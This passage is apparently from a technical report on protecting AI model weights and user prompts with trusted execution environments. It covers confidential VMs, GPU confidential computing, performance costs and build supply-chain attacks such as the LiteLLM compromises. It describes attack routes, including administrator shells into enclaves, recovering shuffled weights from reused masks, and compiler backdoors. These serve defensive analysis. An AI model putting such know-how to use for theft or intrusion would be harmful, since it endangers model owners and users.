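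An allow-list of network destinations helps protect against malicious customers when the host is honest. If a customer takes over the enclave with a malicious prompt, a broad list lets the customer's code send the weights or other people's prompts to an outside server. A list restricted to the KMS and the model's storage leaves the code few destinations. The list doesn't protect against the service provider, because a hostile host can edit it or record what a compromised enclave writes to the socket.

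Some designs allow broader outbound network access for convenience. AWS has published one that gives the enclave a fully routed network interface, so a signing application can use Amazon's services through an ordinary software library. An intruder in that enclave could use the same connections unless another rule blocked them.

Unneeded software inside the enclave adds risk because each open port or extra library may expose more code to hostile input, and an intruder could use any administrative tool left in the image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty container image and adding only the libraries the program needs.

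### Small enclaves, whole virtual machines and the administrator inside

The two kinds of enclave differ in how much code the parties have to trust.

| | Small enclave program | Whole confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Code inside | Model loader, cryptography and a few network clients; on Nitro, also a Linux kernel and start-up programs | Full operating system, background services, GPU drivers, inference software and often cluster software |
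| Administrator inside | Normally none | Possible if remote login or cluster commands still work |
| Existing software | Often needs adapting | Usually runs unchanged |
| GPU | Needs a protected connection to the enclave | Attaches directly to the trusted machine |

An administrator inside the guest can read the data that the TEE is meant to protect. Memory encryption keeps out the host, but programs inside the virtual machine work with decrypted memory, and an account with full privileges can normally inspect all of those programs. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) points out that a Kubernetes cluster administrator can use the standard command `kubectl exec` to enter a confidential virtual machine as its most privileged user. The machine's attestation evidence remains valid throughout.

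The EnclaveX system releases keys to one application instead of to the whole virtual machine. The boot measurement covers an extra module in the guest's kernel, which hashes the AI program and signs the result. A separate attested service compares the hash with the owner's policy before sending the program its keys. An administrator's shell does not match the policy, so it receives no keys. EnclaveX also disables memory dumps in the guest kernel so that the administrator cannot copy the keys from the program's memory.

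It is unclear how well this would withstand a determined administrator. The paper's three research questions all concern speed, and none involves a trial attack. In the tests, EnclaveX added no memory encryption of its own and left memory management to the guest kernel, so an administrator who found a flaw in that kernel could presumably still reach the keys.

EnclaveX caused no measurable slowdown beyond that of the confidential virtual machine. But that machine, running an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on an Nvidia H200, had a throughput overhead of 35.0% to 62.8% compared with an unprotected one. Encrypted transfers to the GPU caused much of this overhead, and larger batches of requests generally reduced it. Attesting the machine and GPU took 1.16 seconds, and attesting the application added 0.015 seconds. Schambach and colleagues measured these attestation times using a test application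 that did nothing, on a pre-production system where they had to skip verifying the processor's signed evidence.

### When the cluster software is hostile

Kubernetes gives administrators access, and its control plane also decides which containers (packaged programs) run on which machines, called nodes. A node normally cannot reject the containers it is assigned. On managed services such as Amazon EKS, the cloud provider runs the control plane and customers cannot attest it. An attacker in the control plane could start a malicious container beside the inference program. If the whole node is one confidential virtual machine, both containers share its kernel. Kubernetes downloads containers after boot, so the boot measurement does not reveal the malicious one. WhatsApp's environment variables had the same weakness.

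Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026), in *C8s*, propose an architecture that leaves the control plane untrusted and takes away its power to decide what may run. It can draw the trusted boundary in either of two places:

- **Around the node:** a program on the node intercepts every container launch and rejects any image whose hash is not on a signed list.
- **Around the pod:** each pod, a group of containers that run together, gets its own confidential virtual machine. Measured software inside it accepts only listed images or those signed by the customer.

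In both versions, an attested certificate service gives network identities and model keys only to pods that pass attestation, so a rogue machine cannot join the encrypted internal network. Asad and colleagues conclude that a compromised control plane can only deny service.

That conclusion looks too strong in light of EnclaveX. An administrator who opens a shell in an approved container starts no new image, so checking image hashes does not stop them. Asad and colleagues omit this attack from their table of control-plane attacks, and they acknowledge that the node-level check does not cover what approved images do once running. Unless the measured software also blocks remote commands, the administrator could read the decrypted weights.

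The list of images is another weak point because the cluster's operator signs it, and an operator who approves a malicious image defeats the check. Outsiders can retrieve only the current and previous lists. A full public history is left to future work.

Giving each pod its own virtual machine protects it from kernel flaws that other pods could exploit. However, each pod then needs a few hundred megabytes of extra memory, may take tens of seconds longer to start in a cloud, and cannot share a GPU with other pods. Asad and colleagues therefore consider the node boundary attractive for high-volume inference by a single customer. The service in the running example would fit if the model owner controlled every container on the node.

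### OpenPcc: an open implementation

*OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source prototype that puts several of these countermeasures into practice. It notes that the Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper came without a deployable implementation, and builds a service from Intel TDX and an Nvidia H100. A request proceeds as follows:

1. The inference node, a confidential virtual machine, creates a key pair at start-up and includes the public key in its attestation evidence.
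2. Intel's attestation service checks the evidence from the processor and the GPU and returns one signed token covering both.
3. The user's software checks the token's signature, confirms that debugging is off on both chips, and verifies that the token covers the node's public key.
4. It encrypts the prompt so that only this node can read it, and a gateway forwards the ciphertext.
5. The node runs the model, encrypts the answer and wipes the prompt and intermediate data before the answer leaves.

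The node's image is designed to have no remote login, shell, privileged account or package manager, so an administrator like the one in EnclaveX would have no shell to open. The load balancers, the gateway and a planned relay to hide users' IP addresses are outside the trusted boundary. The gateway handles only ciphertext, but it can see those addresses until the relay is in place.

OpenPcc is also not designed to protect the weights. Its threat model covers prompts and answers, and its test model, Llama-3-8B, is freely downloadable. To protect them, a model owner would have to encrypt the weights and release the key only after attestation.

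The prototype in *OpenPcc* has looser checks than its design suggests. The client accepts a processor whose security status is "OutOfDate", so a provider that withholds firmware updates still passes. The description of the implemented checks lists only the firmware measurement from the virtual machine's software, but the security analysis assumes that the client also checks the kernel and the application. If the client doesn't check them, a host could change the inference program and still pass. *OpenPcc* rates its own system as meeting all seven of its criteria, although the relay, a reproducible image and a public log of approved measurements are still future work.

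Attestation takes about 2.0 seconds, or 3.3 seconds on a cold start, but the client can reuse the result for about five minutes. Spread over 100 requests, it adds 21.9 milliseconds to each. Across 16 combinations of prompt length and batch size, the wait for the first token rose by a median of 6.73%, with a maximum of 28.9% for a single short prompt. Later tokens arrived a median of 3.78% more slowly.

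These overheads are low partly because OpenPcc was compared with an unprotected server behind the same gateway, and the gateway itself slows the model. With 64 simultaneous requests and prompts of 1,024 tokens, the unprotected model produced 63 tokens per second for each request when it ran directly, but only 26 through the gateway. EnclaveX's much higher overheads were measured on a server running Nvidia's optimised inference software, and are probably a better guide for a provider that has already tuned its service for speed.

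## Extending the protection to GPUs and other accelerators

A confidential virtual machine protects data in the main processor and its memory, but a large language model does most of its arithmetic on an accelerator, a separate chip with its own memory, firmware and debugging features. The weights and activations (the intermediate numbers the model calculates from a prompt) have to cross to that chip. An enclave can safely use a hostile disk or network card by encrypting everything it sends there, because those devices only store or carry data. However, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a GPU needs data in plaintext to calculate with it.

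A host that cannot read the enclave may try to read the accelerator instead. It could dump the chip's memory, load a second program onto it, or record the traffic on PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU. It could also use the server's management controller, a small computer that technicians use to administer the machine remotely. Performance counters, which developers use to find slow code, can also reveal something about the calculation.

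### Four ways to include the accelerator

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two approaches, one using an accelerator with its own TEE and the other bridging the CPU enclave to an accelerator without one. Each approach has two variants, which differ in where the plaintext appears.

| Design | How the weights reach the accelerator | Where plaintext exists |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator TEE alone | The accelerator obtains the data key, and the host only passes on ciphertext | Accelerator |
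| Accelerator TEE and CPU enclave | The enclave decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator | CPU enclave and accelerator |
| Bridge with restricted access | The enclave sends plaintext over a link that the hardware reserves for it | CPU enclave, link and accelerator |
| Bridge from a whole virtual machine | The virtual machine uses the accelerator as one of its own devices | Virtual machine, link and accelerator |

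Using the accelerator TEE alone exposes the least, because no program on the main processor handles the secrets. Nvidia's GPUs use the second design and can run in confidential mode only alongside a confidential virtual machine.

Restricted access can mean that only certain processor cores can access the accelerator, or that each side can write to a memory area that only the other side can read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the bridged approach "not airtight", because anyone who can record traffic on the link can see the data. The accelerator also needs isolated memory and disabled debugging. If the enclave program fails to turn on these protections, it sends the weights to an unprotected chip, which is an introduced risk even when the hardware is sound.

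### From the CPU enclave to the GPU

Suppose the owner of the trillion-weight model compresses it to one byte per weight, or 1 TB. It then fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, which have about 183 GB of usable memory each. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the main stages of a transfer:

1. The GPU starts in confidential mode and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Nvidia's driver, inside the confidential virtual machine, agrees on session keys with the GPU.
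2. The virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation evidence before it lets any program use the GPU. Forged evidence would defeat this check.
3. The virtual machine decrypts the weights with the data key.
4. The driver encrypts the weights again with a session key and places the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory open to both the host and the GPU.
5. The GPU copies the ciphertext over PCIe, checks it for changes and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.
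6. The GPUs calculate with the plaintext and exchange intermediate results over NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs. The answer returns to the virtual machine through a bounce buffer.

The host can read and overwrite the bounce buffer but gains little by doing so. The data in it is encrypted with AES-GCM, which also detects any change, and both ends keep a message counter to prevent replay attacks.

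Encryption slows loading. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured 51.6 GB per second from processor to GPU without protection and between 3.5 and about 10 GB per second with it, depending on the test. If all eight GPUs loaded their 125 GB shares at once, the wait would grow from about 2.4 seconds to between about 12 and 36 seconds. This hardly matters for a server that loads a model once and keeps it in GPU memory, but it matters much more for one that keeps part of the model in the main processor's memory and fetches it repeatedly.

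A newer method encrypts the PCIe link in hardware and eliminates the bounce buffer. The processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support it. Blackwell GPUs can support it, but Asad and Grunseid reported in 2026 that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system.

### What Hopper and Blackwell encrypt

Nvidia introduced confidential computing in its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100, and continued it in Blackwell. Published accounts differ on what each generation encrypts, mainly about the GPU's own memory.

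| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Processor to GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU to GPU over NVLink | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |
| GPU memory | Unencrypted; access controls keep the host out | Accounts conflict |
| Debug port and performance counters | Disabled | Disabled |

Nvidia left out NVLink encryption in Hopper's eight-GPU mode to make it faster. The exposed traffic consists largely of activations, which can reveal a prompt. In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconstruct prompts from unmasked activations sent to a GPU, and it was right almost 80% of the time. They did not record NVLink traffic, which may be harder to interpret, but a hospital would be unwise to assume that activations are safe to expose.

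Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) state in *Confidential LLM Inference* that the H100 leaves its memory unencrypted and that the B100, a Blackwell chip, encrypts it, but they had no B100 to test. Asad and Grunseid also write that data stays encrypted in Blackwell's memory, but they leave memory out of their list of the four things that confidential mode encrypts or restricts, and they did not test security. Nertney and Mandakolathur clearly present NVLink encryption as new in Blackwell, but they mention keys for "GPU memories" only in passing, without naming a generation. Until Nvidia states otherwise, a model owner should assume that the weights are unencrypted in the memory of both generations.

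Reading that memory would still be difficult. It is inside the same package as the GPU, so an attacker cannot simply slot an interposer between them, and Gu and colleagues expect that opening the package would probably destroy the chip. Nvidia's threat model covers basic physical attacks, including interposers on PCIe, but excludes sophisticated ones such as this. The cost of ruined chips would not deter every attacker. Chrapek and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $30,000, so the $20 million that might be worth spending on a valuable model would buy more than 600 of them. It would be harder to find the expertise and a GPU that already holds the decrypted weights, but a hostile service provider has many such GPUs.

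The GPU's closed firmware makes all of this hard to check. Gu and colleagues had to infer how the H100 works by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip and comparing them with patents. Their sources disagreed on which of the chip's security processors produces the attestation evidence. They consider the difference harmless because the user has to trust both processors anyway. But RAND's condition for SL4 is that all code in the TEE be audited, which is difficult for a model owner who cannot read the firmware.

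### Scaling beyond eight GPUs

At two bytes per weight, the example model would need more than eight B200s, but Blackwell's encrypted NVLink connects at most eight GPUs. Communication between servers is slower in confidential mode because, according to Asad and Grunseid, network cards can't read GPU memory directly, so data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of about 3 GB per second for confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 GB per second for ordinary ones.

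Nvidia's next generation of hardware is meant to remove this limit. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that puts 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one protected domain.

### What the protection costs in speed

Three sets of tests compare protected and unprotected inference. Chrapek and colleagues tested Intel processors and a rented H100. Asad and Grunseid used one server with eight B200s and changed only whether confidential mode was on. Nvidia published its own results for the newer B300 in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026).

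| Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Intel processor, no GPU | Llama2 7B; 1,024 tokens in, 128 out | 5–11% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One H100 | Llama2 7B; various batch and input sizes | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B; 16 to 64 simultaneous requests | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B; 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
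| Four B200s, patched | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights); 1,024 in, 2,048 out | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, patched | The same | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, patched | MiniMax-M2.7; 1,024 in, 256 out | 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 server, patched | Qwen3.5-397B; 1,024 or 8,192 in, 1,024 out | 1.0–7.5% | Nvidia |

Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance. Only two of its 14 test configurations reached that level, and the average loss was 3.9%. All the testers have some stake in the results, since Intel supported Chrapek's study and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, but their results for well-tuned systems are similar.

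The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed. Much of the delay comes from the encrypted channel that carries the processor's instructions to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that submitting one piece of work took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In one test, the software made about 185 submissions for each step of generation. The slower submissions added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51, and throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. Programmers can avoid most of this delay by recording a long sequence of submissions and launching it as one. In a synthetic test, doing so cut the added time per step from 141% to 4%.

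In confidential mode, standard software also loses time when it copies each new token back to the processor, because the GPU has to wait for the copy instead of working on the next token as it normally would. Moving the copy to a background thread reduced the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as on an unprotected GPU. Similar problems may explain much of the high overhead in the EnclaveX tests, so a provider should check its software before concluding that the hardware is the cause.

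Software cannot remove the performance loss from encrypting NVLink. Most of the loss occurs in the first stage of a request, when the GPUs process the whole prompt and exchange large amounts of data. This stage takes up a smaller share of the total time when answers are longer, so the loss on eight B200s drops from 14% to about 3% or less as answers grow from 256 to 2,048 tokens. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and still gave 94% of the throughput. Training involves more of this traffic and lost 10% to 13% in the same study, or 24% with one lower-precision number format.

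For small models, a service may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues found that, at small batch sizes, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as an Intel processor with TDX. The Intel processor's cost advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128 or with longer prompts. Intel's processors also encrypt their memory, while the H100 does not.

### Google's TPUs

Google runs its Gemini models on TPUs, accelerators it designs itself. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that processes personal data from users' devices and is meant to keep that data from everyone else, including Google. The servers that receive requests run in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors. The models run on a "hardened TPU platform", which Google says has privacy and security properties "comparable to a typical TEE".

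On this platform, which begins with the sixth TPU generation, nobody can open a shell or gain administrative access to user data, even in an emergency. Attestation relies on keys that Google installs at the factory and binds to its Titan security chip. An internal Google service verifies the attestations and issues credentials only to servers that pass. Those servers then encrypt their traffic with one another.

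The user's device checks the first server, which connects to TPU servers that have passed Google's internal check. Users therefore depend on Google to verify the TPUs correctly. An outside auditor has reviewed the design, and Google plans to let experts inspect the attestation evidence. Google mentions memory encryption among its protections but does not specify whether it covers the TPU's own memory or the link to it. "Comparable" is thus Google's own assessment, and outsiders would need more detail than the description gives to confirm it.

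The service also aims only to keep data confidential. Google owns the model, the chips and the data centres, so it does not need to hide the weights from the provider. Another company that put secret weights on TPUs, Amazon's Trainium or AMD's Instinct accelerators would need to verify the attestation evidence itself. Before sending weights to Trainium or Instinct, the owner also needs specific answers from the maker about link encryption, memory encryption, debugging and attestation, because a TEE in the main processor does not settle these questions.

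### Splitting the work with an untrusted GPU

Some designers have tried to protect models without an accelerator TEE, especially models on phones or customers' own machines. They keep a small secret in a CPU enclave and run the heavy arithmetic on an ordinary GPU. In one family of designs, the GPU holds the weights in a secretly shuffled order, and only the enclave can put the data into the matching order.

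The enclave hides its data from the GPU by adding random numbers, called a mask. If the data is *a*, the mask *m* and the weight matrix *W*, the GPU returns (*a* + *m*)*W*, which equals *aW* + *mW*, and the enclave subtracts *mW* to get *aW*. A fresh random mask hides the data completely, but calculating *mW* takes as much work as calculating *aW*, which is the work the GPU was meant to take over. Designers therefore prepare a few masks in advance, perhaps ten, store *mW* for each, and mix the masks in random proportions for every request.

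Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, show that these mixtures are no substitute for fresh masks. In the simplest case, with a single stored mask of (1, 2, 3), every mixture is a multiple of that mask, such as (5, 10, 15), so twice the first number minus the second is always zero. An attacker who calculates the same combination from the masked data learns the value of that combination for the original data, because the mask cancels out. With ten stored masks of 14,336 numbers each, the attacker can separate almost all of the data from the mask in this way. The attacker controls the host and can collect enough examples to work out which combinations cancel.

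For Llama-3 8B, the attack recovered the secret order for one layer in about 6.2 minutes on a single processor thread. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The reconstructed model scored 82.34% on a mathematics test, the same as the original. It ran without the enclave at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version. The attack exploits a flaw in the mathematics of the design and doesn't require any fault in the enclave's hardware.

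The same shortcut undermines checks that the GPU is computing correctly. Soter and TSQP, two earlier systems, mix test inputs with known outputs into the real work. They build these inputs from a small stored set, so an attacker can recognise them, return correct results for them and falsify everything else.

Saini and colleagues tested simulations of the protocols, and their attack on the weights assumes that the designer uses stored masks. They argue that designers have little choice because fresh masks are so slow. Llama-3 8B took 187 seconds to produce its first token after a 128-token prompt with fresh masks, compared with 3.61 seconds with stored ones. Across their tests, fresh masks were 37 to 55 times slower. Storing more masks only lengthened the attack in proportion to the number stored, and using a random subset each time did not stop it.

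SpliTEE, published in September 2026, splits the work differently, adding noise calibrated to limit how much information about a prompt reaches the GPU. It ran small models nearly twice as fast as they ran entirely inside a TDX virtual machine. But it protects only prompts, leaves the weights accessible to the provider, and assumes that the GPU performs every calculation correctly. A model owner who distrusts the host needs protection against theft and tampering, and on current evidence a GPU with its own TEE provides far more of it, with much less slowdown.

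## From source code to enclave: how builds are compromised and checked

The launch check compares only two hashes, whether the model runs on one processor or eight GPUs. It doesn't show who wrote the program, which compiler they used or what a build machine added during the build. A dishonest build engineer, or an outsider who gains control of any step before the measurement, can therefore add code that leaks data without breaking the TEE.

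### From source to measurement

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide a typical enclave build into three steps:

1. A compiler turns source code into a binary, the machine instructions that the processor runs. Python programs skip this step, but most AI programs in Python load libraries that someone else has compiled.
2. A container builder such as Docker combines the program with a base image, which supplies basic system files, and with any interpreter and libraries it needs.
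3. A packaging tool converts the container into an enclave image. On Google's Confidential Space, the developer signs the container's measurements instead.

Suppose malware on the build machine adds a few lines during the first step, so that the program writes the data key to a log the host can read. The engineers measure the modified image and put the result into the KMS policy. At launch, attestation works correctly, since the measurement matches and the hardware's signature is genuine. The KMS then releases the key, and the host copies it from the log.

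Attestation would catch a change made after the measurement, but the parties need another way to show that the measured image came from the source code they reviewed.

### Where an attacker can get in

| Point on the path | What the attacker does | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's workstation | Slips code into the source as an engineer writes it | Review by a second engineer on another machine |
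| Dependency | Publishes a malicious version of a library | Accept only files with a known hash |
| Base image | Hides malware in the system files | Start from an empty image |
| Downloaded tool | Replaces a compiler, packager or scanner | Check the tool's hash before using it |
| Build-machine snapshot | Infects the template from which engineers create new build machines | Recreate the template from verified files |
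| Build server | Swaps a source file during compilation | Independent rebuilding |
| Packaging step | Adds or changes files as the tool assembles the image | Include packaging in the independent rebuild |

Downloaded tools were an early weakness of Intel SGX, a TEE that isolates a single process. Aumasson and Merino showed at the 2016 Black Hat security conference that an enclave build fetched its tools from the vendor's website over plain HTTP, so anyone who could alter that traffic could have supplied malicious ones. HTTPS prevents this but doesn't protect against an attack on the vendor's server, so engineers also need to check tools against a hash from a separate source.

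Two later attacks show why reviewing the source repository is not enough. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers took over the build server of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, in 2020. They replaced a source file during compilation, so the repository stayed clean and the company sent the backdoor to its customers in an update. In 2024, an attacker added a malicious file to the release archive of XZ Utils, a widely used compression package, but not to its repository.

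### The two attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that lets programs call more than 100 AI services. Attackers compromised it twice in 2026, by different routes.

In March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, bypassing LiteLLM's build pipeline. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the probable origin to Trivy, a security scanner in the pipeline that had already been compromised. The malware collected cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours 32 minutes before PyPI quarantined the files, although LiteLLM put the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations did not specify a version and so fetched the newest. The official Docker image was not affected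 because its build specified fixed versions.

In response, LiteLLM introduced a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks, and began signing its Docker images. In October the attackers used this new pipeline to publish a malicious version. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the company had accidentally published an internal tool's master key in May, then removed the file without revoking the key. An attacker used the key to obtain a token that gave control over all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories. According to Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, the attacker then pointed the release pipeline at a lookalike repository, and the pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, notes that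 the stolen credentials let the attacker both submit and approve the packages, so the approval step did not stop the release.

The October version stayed on PyPI for about two hours and had about 49,000 downloads. It also went out as a Docker image, and *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, lists "latest" and "main-stable" among the affected labels. A build that requested the image by one of those labels rather than by its hash could have pulled in the malware without any change to its own code.

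LiteLLM normally runs outside an enclave, but a library inside one could be compromised in the same way. The October malware used a Python start-up hook, so it ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that never used LiteLLM. If an engineer had built an enclave image with the newest LiteLLM during those two hours, the measurement would have covered the malware as part of the image. Access to a build machine could also have given the attacker a more direct route to the weights, because an engineer's stolen cloud credentials may include permission to edit the KMS policy. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

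PyPI recommends two precautions that would have blocked both attacks in most cases. One is a lock file, which lists the hash of every package so that a build rejects any package that doesn't match. The other is a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore packages published in the last few days. Both malicious releases were gone within three hours, so a three-day cooldown would have been long enough. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so engineers need a way to make exceptions.

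Removing libraries helps too, since each one adds maintainers whose credentials an attacker could steal and use to put code into the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend auditing any dependency that engineers can't remove.

### Who may read the code and who builds it

Even if one company builds the enclave carefully and honestly, the other parties cannot tell that it did. The hospital in the running example cannot rule out a hidden leak in the model owner's build, and the model owner cannot rule one out in a build by the cloud provider.

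Checking an enclave build starts with reading its source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two arrangements for this. In the shared-source version, the model owner and the service provider own the code jointly, and each can check that it doesn't leak their secrets or their customers' data. A data owner such as a hospital cannot read the code and has to rely on the provider's review. In the open-source version, anyone can read the code, so the hospital can hire its own auditor. Open source is therefore better for a service that promises confidentiality to data owners, while shared source may be enough if only the weights need protection.

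A company may not want to publish the source code of its inference software because competitors could copy its optimisations. Publishing can also help attackers. For others to check a build containing an urgent security fix, the company has to publish the fix's source promptly, and an attacker can study it before every user has installed the fix. However, keeping the code private gives limited protection against attackers, since they can reverse-engineer the image.

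Published source code is of little use if nobody can connect it to the running program. Secret Network, a blockchain platform that promises private contracts, publishes its source, but the SGX version requires a production binary that the developers sign with an undisclosed key. Outsiders can audit the code but cannot rebuild the enclave that runs it, so they have to trust the developers, which publishing the code was meant to avoid.

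### Rebuilding the program and comparing the result

A reproducible build removes the need to trust the party that builds the enclave image. That party publishes the image, and the others build it again from the same source on their own machines and compare the results. If the images are identical bit for bit, a backdoor can only have come from the source or from something that all the builders used.

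Honest builders often get different binaries from the same source code. Suppose a program displays the time it was compiled. If the model owner builds it at 09:00:00 and the hospital's auditor builds it at 14:30:00, their binaries differ only in three characters of the timestamp. Because the measurements are hashes, they are completely different, and the auditor cannot tell from them alone whether the cause is a harmless timestamp or a three-byte backdoor.

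Both builders can avoid this by using the time of the latest change in the repository instead of the clock. They set it in a variable called `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, which many build tools recognise. Both binaries then contain the same time, and the hashes match. The same problem can recur in the second step, because a container stores a modification time for every file. Python also saves partly processed copies of programs, which by default record when the original file last changed. Builders have to set all these times to fixed values.

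The packaging step can also make a build unreproducible. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) reports that Amazon's standard tool for Nitro Enclaves generally does not produce reproducible builds. The paper's build instead uses Nix, a build system that identifies every input by its hash, and a packaging tool from the bank Monzo. In *Establishing verifiable security*, AWS now promotes reproducible builds for these enclaves as a way to check software without relying on a single vendor.

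### How often rebuilding succeeds

Few projects have enclave builds that others can reproduce. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 TEE deployments, of which only 27 supplied both source code and a measurement or binary for comparison. The researchers compiled 25 of these and reproduced the measurements of seven using public instructions alone. Three more matched after the developers supplied missing details, bringing the total to ten, or 8.7% of the 115 deployments.

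The causes that the researchers could identify were mostly mundane:

| Cause of the mismatch | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The binary records the folder in which someone built it | Microsoft's CCF, a framework for confidential applications | Build in a fixed folder |
| Instructions omit tools or settings | Gramine, which runs Linux programs in SGX, matched only in the developers' own Debian environment | Specify every input by hash |
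| Nobody knows all the dependencies | Ternoa's enclaves | Record and keep copies of them |
| Each build generates a new certificate | SGX versions of Nginx and MongoDB | Supply the certificate after attestation |

The cause is still unknown for 11 of the 17 projects that failed. Comparing hashes shows that something differs but not what, and the researchers had no access to the original build machines.

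Reproducibility varied widely by build system. Among the non-academic projects, three of the seven that used Nix, Bazel or Yocto were reproducible (42.9%), compared with 5.3% of those that named no build system. The sample of seven is small, and teams that choose these tools probably care more about reproducibility to begin with. Still, the tools require developers to specify inputs that ordinary Docker builds leave open.

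Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 SGX developers, and only one described reproducibility as a priority. The effort need not be prohibitive. One team assigned an engineer for five to six weeks, and another developer estimated 5% to 10% of the development effort over several years. Customer demand seems weak. The one developer who treats reproducibility as a selling point said that customers lose interest when they learn what checking involves, and settle for ticking a box.

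Keeping builds reproducible also requires upkeep. Debian, a large Linux distribution, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible system image. Trail of Bits' *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves* (2024) examined reproducible enclave builds from Signal, the messaging service, and MobileCoin, a payment network. Wilde and colleagues later reproduced Signal's measurement but not MobileCoin's. A service that advertises reproducible builds should therefore have someone outside the company rebuild every release.

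### Analysing binaries and relying on third parties

When builds don't match, the parties can fall back on binary analysis. An auditor compiles the reviewed source and compares the result with the published binary, using a tool such as BinDiff that pairs up the functions in the two programs and highlights the differences. The auditor can easily dismiss a changed timestamp but should look more closely at an extra function that opens a network connection.

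Binary analysis is a weaker check because it depends on judgement. A backdoor can be as small as one altered comparison in a security test, and different compiler settings can produce thousands of harmless changes that hide it. Analysts must also repeat the work for every release. The method is therefore much better suited to a small loader that rarely changes than to a complete inference server.

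Python packages are an exception because they often contain the source code. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared the contents of every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the corresponding version in its repository. A check like this can find an added file without analyzing machine code.

The parties can also use an enclave program built by an independent organisation or open-source project. Neither the model owner nor the provider then controls the build, and one careful review can serve many customers. The independent builder should publish evidence from a reproducible build or a binary analysis, because its assurance alone is no more reliable than anyone else's. Popularity is no substitute for this evidence, since LiteLLM had thousands of users and its malicious versions were still downloaded tens of thousands of times before anyone stopped them.

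### The compiler that every builder shares

Independent rebuilding works well against an attack on one builder but poorly against an attack on something that all the builders use. Suppose there are *k* builders, each compromised independently with probability *p*, and a shared tool compromised with probability *q*. If builders always compare their results, a backdoor goes unnoticed when the tool is compromised, or when the tool is sound but every builder is compromised in the same way. The probability is about

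*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*<sup>*k*</sup>

The table uses purely illustrative values of 5% for *p* and 1% for *q*.

| Number of builders | Probability of undetected compromise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.95% |
| 2 | 1.25% |
| 3 | 1.01% |
| 10 | 1.00% |

With three builders, all three are compromised in only about one case in 8,000 (0.05³ = 0.000125), and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared tool. Adding seven more builders would barely reduce the total risk, while halving *q* would cut it to about 0.51%. The formula slightly overstates the risk from the builders, because unconnected attackers would be unlikely to produce identical backdoors. It also assumes that somebody always compares the builds, which understates the risk.

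Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* describes a compromised compiler that inserts a backdoor whenever it compiles a particular program. It also recognises its own source code and adds the same hidden behaviour to any new version of the compiler it builds. The attacker can then delete every trace from the source, and anyone who uses the infected copy to rebuild the compiler from clean code gets another infected copy. If three companies use it to build an enclave, their images will match, but all of them will contain the backdoor.

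Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects against untrusted code. In the same passage, which Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) reproduces, he extends the warning to assemblers, loaders and processor microcode. Flaws planted in microcode are for the hardware's maker to address.

David Wheeler proposed a test for compilers called diverse double-compiling. It requires a second compiler with a separate history:

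1. Use the second compiler to build the suspect compiler from its source. The result should behave like an honest copy of the suspect, although its bytes will differ.
2. Use that result to build the suspect's source again.
3. Compare the output with the binary that the suspect produces from its own source.

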